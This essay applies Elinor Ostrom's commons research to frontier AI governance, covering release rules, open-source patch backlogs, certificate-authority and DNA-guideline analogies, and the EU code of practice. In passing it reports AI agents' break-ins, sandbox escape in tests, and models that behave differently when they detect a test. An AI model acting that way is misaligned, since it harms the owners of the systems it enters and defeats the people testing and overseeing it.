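The aggregation rule shows most clearly who holds power. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical", ran the tests and concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". *Path to Astra* does not name the person or committee that approved the release, or mention a role for any government. President Trump's June order did not change the aggregation rule, but a House bill introduced in November would. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would generally make deployment depend on carrying out the National Security Agency's recommendations. OpenAI could still decide which customers got access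 first.

The federal arrangement also shows why Ostrom distinguished rules-in-use from written rules. The White House finalized its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covered and who had access to it, and called the system "de facto" licensing. Developers can formally decline to take part, but whether they can do so in practice depends on how officials would respond, which outsiders cannot judge from a document they have not seen.

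Frontier AI deployment involves all three levels of rule-making. OpenAI applies an operational rule when it admits an organization to Daybreak Access. It makes a collective choice when it revises the Preparedness Framework, as does California's legislature when it amends SB 53. If Congress decided whether states may regulate frontier models at all, it would be making a constitutional choice in Ostrom's sense, even though the US Constitution would not change.

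OpenAI acts at two of these levels because it writes a framework and then has to follow it. Fishers who vote on their own catch limits also make rules they have to follow, but they suffer if the fish run out, whereas much of the harm from a misused model would fall on outsiders. The governments those outsiders elect set some of the rules in the table, but not the rule for deciding whether to release a model.

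### Eight design principles

The IAD framework describes institutions but does not identify which rules work. Ostrom first looked for specific rules that kept resources productive, but the successful ones varied so much from place to place that she gave up. In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, she instead set out eight general features that long-lasting institutions shared and that failed ones lacked. She called them design principles, although the fishers and farmers had not consciously followed them. She later suggested that "best practices" might have been a less confusing name.

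Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) carried out the main test of these principles in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book and drew 77 cases from the more detailed ones. Each case covers one or more communities managing a resource. For each, they recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had succeeded. They split three of the principles into two parts each, as the table does. A case counts in favor of a principle if the community succeeded with it or failed without it.

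| Principle | What it requires | Cases for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. User boundaries | It is clear who may use the resource | 53 to 10 |
| 1B. Resource boundaries | It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 29 to 13 |
| 2A. Fit with local conditions | Limits on use suit the place and the resource | 25 to 5 |
| 2B. Proportionality | Users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute | 20 to 2 |
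| 3. Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them | 36 to 13 |
| 4A. Monitoring | Monitors actively check the resource and its users | 50 to 13 |
| 4B. Accountable monitors | The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 to 3 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on how serious the offense is and on its context | 25 to 11 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 to 10 |
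| 7. Right to organize | Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules | 35 to 16 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Several layers of organization share the work of governing | 34 to 17 |

Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The reviewers scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the mean was 3.73. The nine mainly theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so a large part of the criticism came from theory rather than fieldwork.

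The principle with the best ratio was that monitors should answer to the users. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that both had paid guards. In one, the users hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards and the users had no such control. By the end of the study, people there were taking too much timber.

### How far to trust the review

These ratios make the evidence look stronger than it is. For principle 8, 34 of 51 cases counted as support, but about 29 would have done so by chance, because most of the communities succeeded and most had several layers of organization. Of the 20 communities that failed, 13 had these layers. Principle 8 is also the only one whose link with success missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for user boundaries is much better, since 31 of the 33 successful communities had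 them but only 8 of the 30 failed ones did.

Cox and colleagues left an entry blank when a study did not mention a principle or was too vague about it, so the figures for proportionality rest on only 22 of the 77 cases. Researchers are probably more likely to mention a feature when they think it mattered, which would inflate the apparent support for the principles. Because of the missing data, Cox and colleagues also could not analyze the principles together. They could not tell, for example, whether accountable monitoring works by itself or mostly appears in communities that have the other features.

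When the reviewers' reading of the evidence differed from an original researcher's conclusion, they recorded the researcher's conclusion. This kept their own views out of the results but made the results depend on the researchers' views, and 60 of the 91 studies explicitly evaluated Ostrom's principles. Two people scored each study and used the lower score when they disagreed, but only one person coded some of the individual cases. An earlier version of the review, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009), covered 112 studies and reported a higher mean of 4.01. Only some studies in that version had two scorers, which may explain part of the difference.

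Even a reliable association would not show that a principle causes success. One study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, and attributed this to villages hiring guards when their forests are already in trouble. Causation could run backward for other principles too, since a community that already gets along may find it easier to hold meetings and settle disputes.

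Some critics think the principles leave out what matters most. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful groups were able to satisfy the principles because they were communities of "mutually vulnerable actors", whose members could all be hurt by one another. Other researchers warned that participation can be merely formal, with powerful members or outside officials making the real decisions. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete and think the principles make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

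The review analyzed only communities managing local resources, but it suggests that participation, conflict resolution and a fair match of costs and benefits would plausibly also help at larger scales.

### Polycentric governance

The eighth principle, nesting, is related to an older idea. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband), Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren wrote about American metropolitan areas, where dozens of cities, districts and agencies provided overlapping services. Reformers considered this chaotic and wanted to merge these bodies. The three men called such an area "polycentric", meaning that it had many formally independent centers of decision-making. They argued that these centers could work as a coherent system if they took account of one another, for example by competing, signing contracts or taking disputes to a common forum. Whether they did so in a particular place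 was an empirical question.

In the 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared large, centralized police departments with smaller ones serving similar neighborhoods. Across several cities, they found no large, centralized department that outperformed the smaller ones on multiple measures. They also studied 80 metropolitan areas and found that the most efficient departments produced more with the same resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few. For radio communication and crime laboratories, however, areas with only a few providers were more efficient.

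This work suggests when several authorities are likely to do better than one. Small units have an advantage when the job depends on closely monitoring what people do and what it costs. Residents also need to be able to move to a place that suits them better, and a community that buys a service from a larger provider must be able to switch providers. Some tasks still work better at a large scale, so the system needs units of different sizes.

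McGinnis (2011), in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance*, adds that institutions people build from the bottom up should have more legitimacy and participation. Those who choose the rules also know local conditions, so the rules should fit better and be more effective in the long run. These advantages are weaker if the people most affected have no seat in any of the decision-making centers.

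Independent authorities can also damage one another's work. UC Davis' *Polycentric Governance* (2017) describes research led by Jack Mewhirter that found "negative institutional externalities", where a decision in one forum leads to worse outcomes in another. The secret federal framework might have this effect. Conner asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which would deprive the UK institute of the access it needs.

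McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel argue that polycentric arrangements can decay from within, through the same features that make them attractive. When there are many places to influence the rules, groups with money and staff can be active in all of them, while others can barely keep up with one. Each success can leave the stronger groups better placed for the next round. Each authority can repair only its own part, so it tends to make small adjustments, and no one may be responsible for a problem that needs several authorities to act at once. As the rules accumulate, the public has more trouble working out whom to blame, which gives authorities less reason to improve.

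Large AI developers already lobby in Sacramento, Albany and Washington, which ordinary citizens and small research groups cannot easily do. This makes the first of these problems a real possibility for frontier AI but does not prove that decay has begun.

It is also unclear how common such decay is or how long it takes. Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, reviewed the field and found that studies had largely not addressed how polycentric systems change over time. They propose that researchers track how a system's context and daily operations produce outcomes, and how those outcomes lead people to adjust the system. Without such studies, there is little basis for predicting whether a group of independent authorities will correct its mistakes or let them become entrenched, especially when the technology it governs changes every few months.

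## Testing whether frontier AI fits the commons model

A trained AI model doesn't fit Ostrom's definition of a common-pool resource well. Its developer can exclude people by refusing them an account, and one customer's use doesn't leave less of the model for others. Her findings apply only if developers share some other resource that can be used up and that is hard to keep people from using. Public trust, software defenders' capacity to make repairs, or a margin of safety that everyone relies on might be such a resource.

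### What developers might be using up

Public trust fits the commons model in one respect, because an incident at one developer can bring demands on all of them. The White House Accord followed break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, but it also committed Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI to new controls. A careless company therefore bears only part of the harm it causes, like Hardin's herder. The model fits less well when trust moves between companies, because customers who leave a careless developer may go to a careful one, which then gains from the incident. It is also hard to apply because no one can measure trust well enough to decide how much of it each developer may use up.

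The capacity to repair software is a much better candidate, and figures show the strain on it. Most software includes open-source code, which anyone may use. Its maintainers are often small teams or single volunteers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find security flaws by itself, and gave about 50 partners access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that the main limit on progress was how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them.

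Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source projects. As of May 22, it had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, according to company figures quoted in a post on Openwall (2026). Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) points out that this is about 25 verified flaws and one and a half repairs a day. Some maintainers release fixes without announcing them, so the true number of repairs is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to close the gap. Resilient Cyber's *The receipts are in* notes that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

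Maintainers' capacity to review reports meets both parts of Ostrom's definition. Anyone can send a maintainer a report, and the hours an engineer spends on one report are not available for the next. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption project, received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, OpenSSL says it received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, of which 43 led to an entry in the public catalog of flaws. Each of the others took about as much expert time, and sometimes more, because proving that a bug can't be exploited is often harder than proving that it can.

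Some organizations have tried to restrict access. The lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool, ended the project's payments for bug reports in January. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting submissions to its open-source reward program on October 1.

The strain may be less dangerous than it looks from the totals. FIRST, an association of security response teams, expects about 66,000 newly cataloged flaws in 2026. But Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that few of them need urgent action and that the urgent workload has stayed flat. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 flaws rated high or critical in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Both findings can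 be true, because attackers exploit only a small share of serious flaws. The backlog would become much more dangerous if AI let attackers exploit a larger share.

People can also enlarge this resource, which fishers can rarely do with a fish stock. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* lists five industry projects to help maintainers. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program to receive reports of flaws and speed up repairs. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argues that the AI developers adding to the workload should help handle it.

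A shared margin of safety is harder to define. One workable measure is the time between when a developer first builds a dangerous capability and when anyone can use it without restrictions. Defenders everywhere use that time to prepare, and a developer that rushes a release may leave them all less of it. But there is no stock to count and no agreed minimum for the margin.

### Who loses and who decides

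In Ostrom's laboratory game, a participant who added a token to the pool cost the other seven money, but all eight were in the room and could agree to stop. OpenSSL's engineers have no vote on how many reports AI tools generate, and a hospital running unpatched software has even less influence. AI developers could therefore reach an agreement that suits all of them without reducing outsiders' losses.

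Frontier AI has few developers, and five or ten companies can negotiate more easily than thousands of fishers. But a dominant company can ignore an agreement or shape it to suit itself, and its smaller competitors may be unable to stop it.

### Monitoring and the pace of change

Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, listed five conditions that make a shared resource easier to govern:

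1. People can monitor the resource and its use, and verify and understand the information, at fairly low cost.
2. The resource, its users, the technology and social conditions change at a moderate rate.
3. Users communicate often, face to face, and have dense social networks.
4. Users can exclude outsiders at fairly low cost.
5. Users support effective monitoring and enforcement.

Few places meet all five, so missing one does not rule out shared governance.

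Frontier AI meets the monitoring condition only for released models. Any organization with access to a public model can run standard tests on it. Outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Once people run a downloaded model on their own machines, nobody can easily see what they do with it.

Estimates based on plenty of data can still be wrong. Dietz and colleagues describe how Canadian scientists in the 1980s estimated the stock of northern cod from offshore catches. Inshore fishers doubted the estimates because the fish they caught were getting smaller. The government allowed large catches, and the fishery collapsed. A frontier AI developer's staff may be in a similar position to the inshore fishers, since they can notice problems that don't show up in published test results.

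Frontier AI departs more clearly from the commons model in its pace of change. The research organization Epoch AI combines many test results into one score for each model in its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, about five models would take the lead in the time SB 53 took to pass.

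Turnover exaggerates the pace somewhat, because a tiny improvement can change the leader when competitors are close, so the score itself is a better guide. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put the rise in the top score at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. A later Epoch AI analysis found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier advances each year by nearly twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is about 8 points. A steady trend helps rule-makers plan, but they can't tell from the score which new dangers to expect.

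### Communication, outsiders and enforcement

The leading American developers probably communicate enough. Their executives answer one another's proposals within days, and the Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly. But talk between competitors does not necessarily build trust, and antitrust law may make it risky for them to agree on when to release products.

Communication is much worse among the people using the models. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, said its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Each researcher was using up maintainers' time without knowing what the others had sent.

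Excluding outsiders is harder still, mainly because anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that open models have trailed the best closed models in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in hacking ability seems to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for previous open-weight models.

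Outsiders may be further behind than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Developers' unreleased models are presumably even further ahead. But even if outsiders were a year behind, a restriction agreed among today's leaders would work only until the outsiders caught up.

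Training a strong open-weight model can also take less computation than the law's threshold. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about one-seventeenth of California's threshold. The White House's voluntary review does not cover open-weight models either, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

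Z.ai followed part of the American companies' practice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. It is encouraging that an outsider adopted a norm nobody could impose on it. But two weeks is short when repairs can take months, and Z.ai cannot recall the weights once people have them. In October, Epoch researchers reported using GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the repaired versions reached users. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

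On enforcement, developers have supported disclosure much more than penalties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and the Accord that all three later signed has no penalties. Dietz and colleagues found that voluntary programs seem to succeed when early volunteers do better than laggards and when other measures also give people a reason to comply. Anthropic's pledge to pause would instead have benefited the laggards.

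The review also gives a reason to involve developers in writing the rules. Maine's lobster fishers strongly influenced the state's restrictions on their catch, and compliance was very high. Officials set the state's groundfish rules using models the fishers did not believe, and compliance was fairly low.

Where the conditions are missing, Dietz and colleagues recommend several overlapping layers of authority and a mix of institutions, with rules designed to change. They also advise guarding against unlikely disasters even if this means giving something up in the short run. Their example of global success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments backed that treaty, but they do not back the developers' agreements with one another.

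### What scholars applying Ostrom to AI have shown

Most of this literature is about projects that resemble Ostrom's cases more than OpenAI does. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues that data, computing power, models, shared knowledge and energy can all be commons. Copying a dataset does not use it up, but hosting and documenting it takes scarce time and money. He classifies arrangements by which of these resources people share and which of Ostrom's design principles they apply. His examples include data cooperatives, public supercomputers, and BigScience, a research collaboration that built an openly licensed language model.

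Garrido-Merchán usefully classifies a neglected group of institutions, but the classification is not evidence that they work better than companies or regulators. He says a commons differs most sharply from a firm in collective choice, which means that most of those affected can help change the rules. A frontier developer whose executives decide on releases does not meet that standard.

The Reflexive Machine's *Governing the Ungovernable* (2025), by Luis Lozano Paredes, compares three communities. Prime Intellect pools computing power and lets holders of digital tokens vote on decisions. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on a chat server and does its research in public. Hugging Face combines company policy with moderation by its users. Lozano Paredes first argued that such arrangements could complement or even replace state regulation, but his "more honest answer" to whether AI can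 be governed at all is that he does not know. The cases show that people can build AI together without a conventional hierarchy, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a company would hold back a profitable model because its competitors asked it to.

Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses an equation from evolutionary biology to split the change in average performance across organizations into two parts, one from better-performing groups expanding and the other from better-performing members gaining ground within their group. He models Ostrom's principles as rules that change the payoffs so that cooperation becomes worthwhile. Harré acknowledges that the equation includes no assumptions about causes. It can describe what happens if sanctions change developers' incentives, but evidence is needed to show whether they would. The paper is also mainly about companies that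 use AI agents, rather than rival developers writing rules together.

### How browser makers and certificate issuers share the rules

Web security certificates are a closer comparison, because competing companies write the rules for a technology that has kept changing. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files after checking that the applicant controls the name. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts, and any of them can issue a certificate for almost any site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and created a false certificate for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

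Trust in certificates is thus a shared resource that one careless issuer can damage for everyone. Issuers and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, founded in 2005. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and more than half of those cast by browser makers, so neither group can outvote the other.

In 2019 the members voted on cutting the maximum certificate life from 825 days to 398, which would limit the damage from a bad certificate. All the browser makers that voted supported the proposal, but about two-thirds of the issuers opposed it, and it failed. Early in 2020 Apple announced that it would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days anyway, and issuers had to comply because a certificate is little use if iPhones reject it. In 2025 the forum agreed, with no votes against, to shorten the limit in stages to 47 days by 2029. The issuers'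 vote still matters, but they know when they vote that browser makers can act without their agreement.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, makes violations visible. An issuer sends each new certificate to several logs, whose operators commit to publishing it, usually within a day, by returning signed timestamps. Chrome has required these timestamps for new certificates since 2018. Each log also publishes a single number computed from all its entries, so if an operator secretly altered an old entry, the entries would no longer match the number published earlier. Anyone can read the logs, so a bank can search them for certificates in its name that it never requested.

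The logs helped expose Symantec, then one of the largest issuers. In September 2015 Google found certificates for its own domain that it had not authorized. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Further checks found 164 more for existing domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In 2017 Google concluded that Symantec had also failed to supervise partners who had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec disputed the scale and put the number of faulty certificates at 127. Chrome stopped trusting the company's old certificates in stages, finishing in October 2018, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. The phase-out was slow because so many websites depended on Symantec, which suggests that a large offender gets more time even under a system that works.

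Entrust lost its status as a trusted certificate issuer without any known attack on users. In 2024 it found that it had issued more than 26,000 certificates with a required field missing, and it did not revoke them by the deadline because revoking them would disrupt customers. Google cited a pattern of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome stopped trusting new Entrust certificates that November but kept accepting existing ones until they expired, so customers had time to switch.

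AI has no close equivalent of the browser makers. They answer to users who suffer when a certificate is false, and most do not depend on selling certificates, so they can afford to punish an issuer. Large cloud companies could refuse to run a developer's models, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested heavily in the developers they would have to police. People can also run open-weight models on their own computers. Dangerous capabilities are also harder to detect than faulty certificates, which anyone can inspect, because a capability may remain hidden until someone finds the right way to test for it.

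The logs also work because browsers reject certificates without timestamps, whereas an AI model runs just as well without the transparency report that SB 53 requires.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Biologists wrote rules for a new technology in the 1970s, after they learned to combine DNA from different species. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria, until they understood the risks better. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that banned some experiments and set four levels of laboratory containment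 for others.

Several of Ostrom's conditions held. The field was small, and many of the researchers knew one another. They also had a stake in the rules they wrote, because laboratory workers would probably have been the first to catch a dangerous organism. Neighbors were at risk too, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it. The NIH could enforce its guidelines through funding. Martin Cline, a physician at UCLA, lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. But the NIH could only ask companies that took none of its money to comply, and Congress never passed any of the bills that would have required them to.

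The NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1978, as the work continued without any known outbreak and experiments suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared. In one test, bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The methods under study changed slowly enough for such results to remain useful, whereas Anthropic's models changed too quickly for its long laboratory trial of biological risk to keep up.

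## Choosing who writes the rules and whom they cover

Frontier AI only partly fits the commons model, but anyone designing shared rules for it still has to decide who writes them and which developers must follow them.

### Four ways to divide the drafting

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described "enforced self-regulation" in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each firm writes rules for its own circumstances and submits them to a regulator, which approves them or sends them back as too weak. Once approved, the rules have legal force. The firm also pays for its own inspectors, whose head must tell the regulator if management overrules them. American airlines work partly this way. Each writes its own pilot-training program, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve.

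SB 53 has much of this structure, but it doesn't require an official to approve a developer's framework. An agency with that job would need staff who can tell when a developer has set a danger threshold too high, and who can work quickly. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026, so an agency approving every change would have had to review about one a month from Anthropic alone.

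Ayres and Braithwaite knew that a regulator and a firm that negotiate in private may become too comfortable with each other. They proposed giving public-interest groups a seat at the negotiations and the same information and right to sue as the regulator. SB 53 gives outside groups none of these.

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer studied a looser approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), in which the law requires a firm to analyze its risks and write a plan for them but lets the firm decide what goes in the plan. They argued that this approach suits industries where firms differ too much for a single technical standard and officials can't easily measure the result they want. Frontier AI fits that description because nobody can yet measure how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe.

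American food law uses this approach. A meat plant has to write a plan that identifies where contamination could get in and sets limits at each of those points, and it has to record its checks. Federal inspectors also test the meat for salmonella, which gives them some idea of whether the plan works. SB 53 requires a plan but has no equivalent of the salmonella test.

There is some evidence that compulsory planning changes what firms do. Lori Bennear found in 2007 that American factories in states that required pollution-prevention planning cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, although the effect faded after about six years. The finding may not carry over to AI, because a factory saves money when it wastes fewer chemicals, whereas a developer loses revenue when it delays a model.

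Hadfield and Clark (2023) instead propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments require developers to buy regulation from private regulators, which could be companies or nonprofits. (Clark co-founded Anthropic.) A private regulator's authority would come partly from its contract with the developer and partly from the government, which would authorize it to impose requirements or collect fines. In their earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the government licenses several regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve outcomes the government has set. The regulators compete for customers, but the license is supposed to stop them from competing by offering less safety.

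*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that join get some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball hopes competition between private bodies will lead to better ways to regulate, including ways that use AI. California moved in this direction in September 2026 with a law on independent verification organizations.

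Regulatory markets depend on the government being able to define and measure the outcome it wants. For example, it could limit how often a model escapes from its sandbox in a standard test, but a model that detects signs of a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The market would also be tiny. If three regulators shared eight developers, each regulator would have two or three customers, and losing one could cost it a third or half of its income. Regulators would consider that risk when deciding how strict to be.

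The remaining approach is for companies, officials and other parties to negotiate a common text. Coglianese found in 1997 that rules the US Environmental Protection Agency had negotiated took about as long to write as its other rules, and ended up in court at least as often. This offers little support for advocates' expectation that negotiation will save time because people who helped write a rule have less reason to fight it.

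| Approach | What the regulator must know | How fast a rule can change | Who has little say | How capture would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm writes rules and the regulator approves them | Whether each developer's rules are strict enough | As fast as officials can review changes | Outside groups, unless the law gives them a seat | Officials approve nearly every draft unchanged |
| The law requires a risk-management process | Whether the developer has a plan and follows it | Within days, if the developer wants | Everyone outside the developer | Plans get longer but never delay a release |
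| The parties negotiate a code | What is feasible, and which objections are self-serving | Months for the text, weeks for its interpretation | Groups without the staff to keep up | The text moves toward companies' wording after closed meetings, and nobody explains why |
| The government licenses private regulators | Whether outcomes meet the government's targets | Quickly for methods, slowly for targets | People at risk, who don't choose the regulator | Developers switch to the most lenient regulator, which keeps its license |

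These signs are reasons to investigate, not proof. Officials who approve every draft may simply be getting good drafts.

### How the EU drafted its code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most fully documented case of a negotiated code for frontier AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators introduced the concept of general-purpose AI late in their work on the AI Act and left the provisions on it relatively vague, so the code's drafters had a lot to decide. The code was meant to fill the gap between August 2025, when the duties would apply, and the arrival of formal technical standards, which could take three years or more.

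The European Commission's AI Office opened the process on September 30, 2024, with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs held the pen. Farrell and Emborg (2025), policy specialists at two nonprofits, explain that the Commission required them to have no financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality. They divided the work among four groups:

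- Nuria Oliver, who directs an AI research foundation in Spain, and the law professor Alexander Peukert led on transparency and copyright.
- Matthias Samwald, a researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, led on identifying and assessing risks.
- Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, led on technical safeguards.
- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led on companies' internal risk management.

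An organization could send one representative to each group. The chairs released drafts on November 14 and December 19, 2024, and on March 11, 2025, and took written comments on each. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline of May 2. The process took just over nine months from the first meeting to publication, slightly longer than SB 53 took to become law.

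Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justifies this by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers. The workshops ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Commission promised summary minutes to everyone in the wider process.

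Some access of this kind was probably necessary, since the chairs could not have judged which tests were feasible without asking the people who run them. Developers are also likely to be more open about their weaknesses when nobody can quote them by name.

### Complaints about privileged access

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on lobbying papers and interviews with participants. Sources said the other participants never received the promised minutes. Fifteen of the reported workshop invitees, nearly half, were American companies, while about 350 other organizations had no access.

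In the large meetings, those organizations had to submit questions beforehand through an app. Participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. People could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or type comments. Civil-society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. One participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

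The best evidence of developers' influence concerns discrimination. The second draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for this assessment to be optional, and the third draft made it so. On copyright, the third draft replaced a duty to investigate datasets from third parties with a promise to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

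This is what capture would look like, but it doesn't show that the workshops caused the changes. The companies were also lobbying national governments. Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, and the Commission was already promising lighter regulation. The chairs may also have found the argument convincing, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate too. Minutes of the workshops might have shown what caused the changes.

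Google also complained about the process, saying that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. They did, but the numbers matter little when thirteen people write the text and can meet some participants privately. Jimmy Farrell, one of the two nonprofit specialists, told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise because the Commission gave developers direct access but also included civil society, though the Act did not require it to.

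The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. Microsoft had given one of them, Wavestone, a partner award, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying corporate members of another, the think tank CEPS. By June the dispute had led to a formal complaint to the EU Ombudsman, according to Euronews. Insiders said the consultants organized meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments. This gave them less power than drafting would have, although a summary can leave out an objection. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem for democratic representation.

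A group of European lawmakers had a more basic objection. In a letter reported in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they accused the drafters of reinterpreting and narrowing a law that Parliament and the member states had already agreed on. Giving civil society equal time in the workshops would not have resolved this objection, because if a code is supposed to explain how to comply with a statute, its negotiators have no mandate to decide which of the statute's risks still count.

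Experts on European AI policy also seem wary of the approach. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed fewer than 20 of them and found that they tended to disagree that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards and codes. To keep the law up to date, they gave more weight to amendments by the Commission than to standard-setting with industry.

### Who signed, and what they agreed to

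The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list either.

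Meta still has to obey the AI Act. Farrell and Emborg explain that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information, while the Commission will trust signatories more and may consider their commitments when setting fines. By contrast, a company that declines to sign the White House Accord risks little more than bad publicity.

During the drafting, however, the large developers had a lot of leverage because they could refuse to sign. One civil-society participant told the campaigners that the code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures. Meta and Google had both threatened to stay out. Google eventually signed and Meta did not, so the concessions may have helped to win Google over.

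The result is still more demanding than SB 53 in one important respect, because a signatory must determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before going ahead with it. But the company defines what is acceptable, so this requirement is much weaker than a government veto. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on the developers' own declarations.

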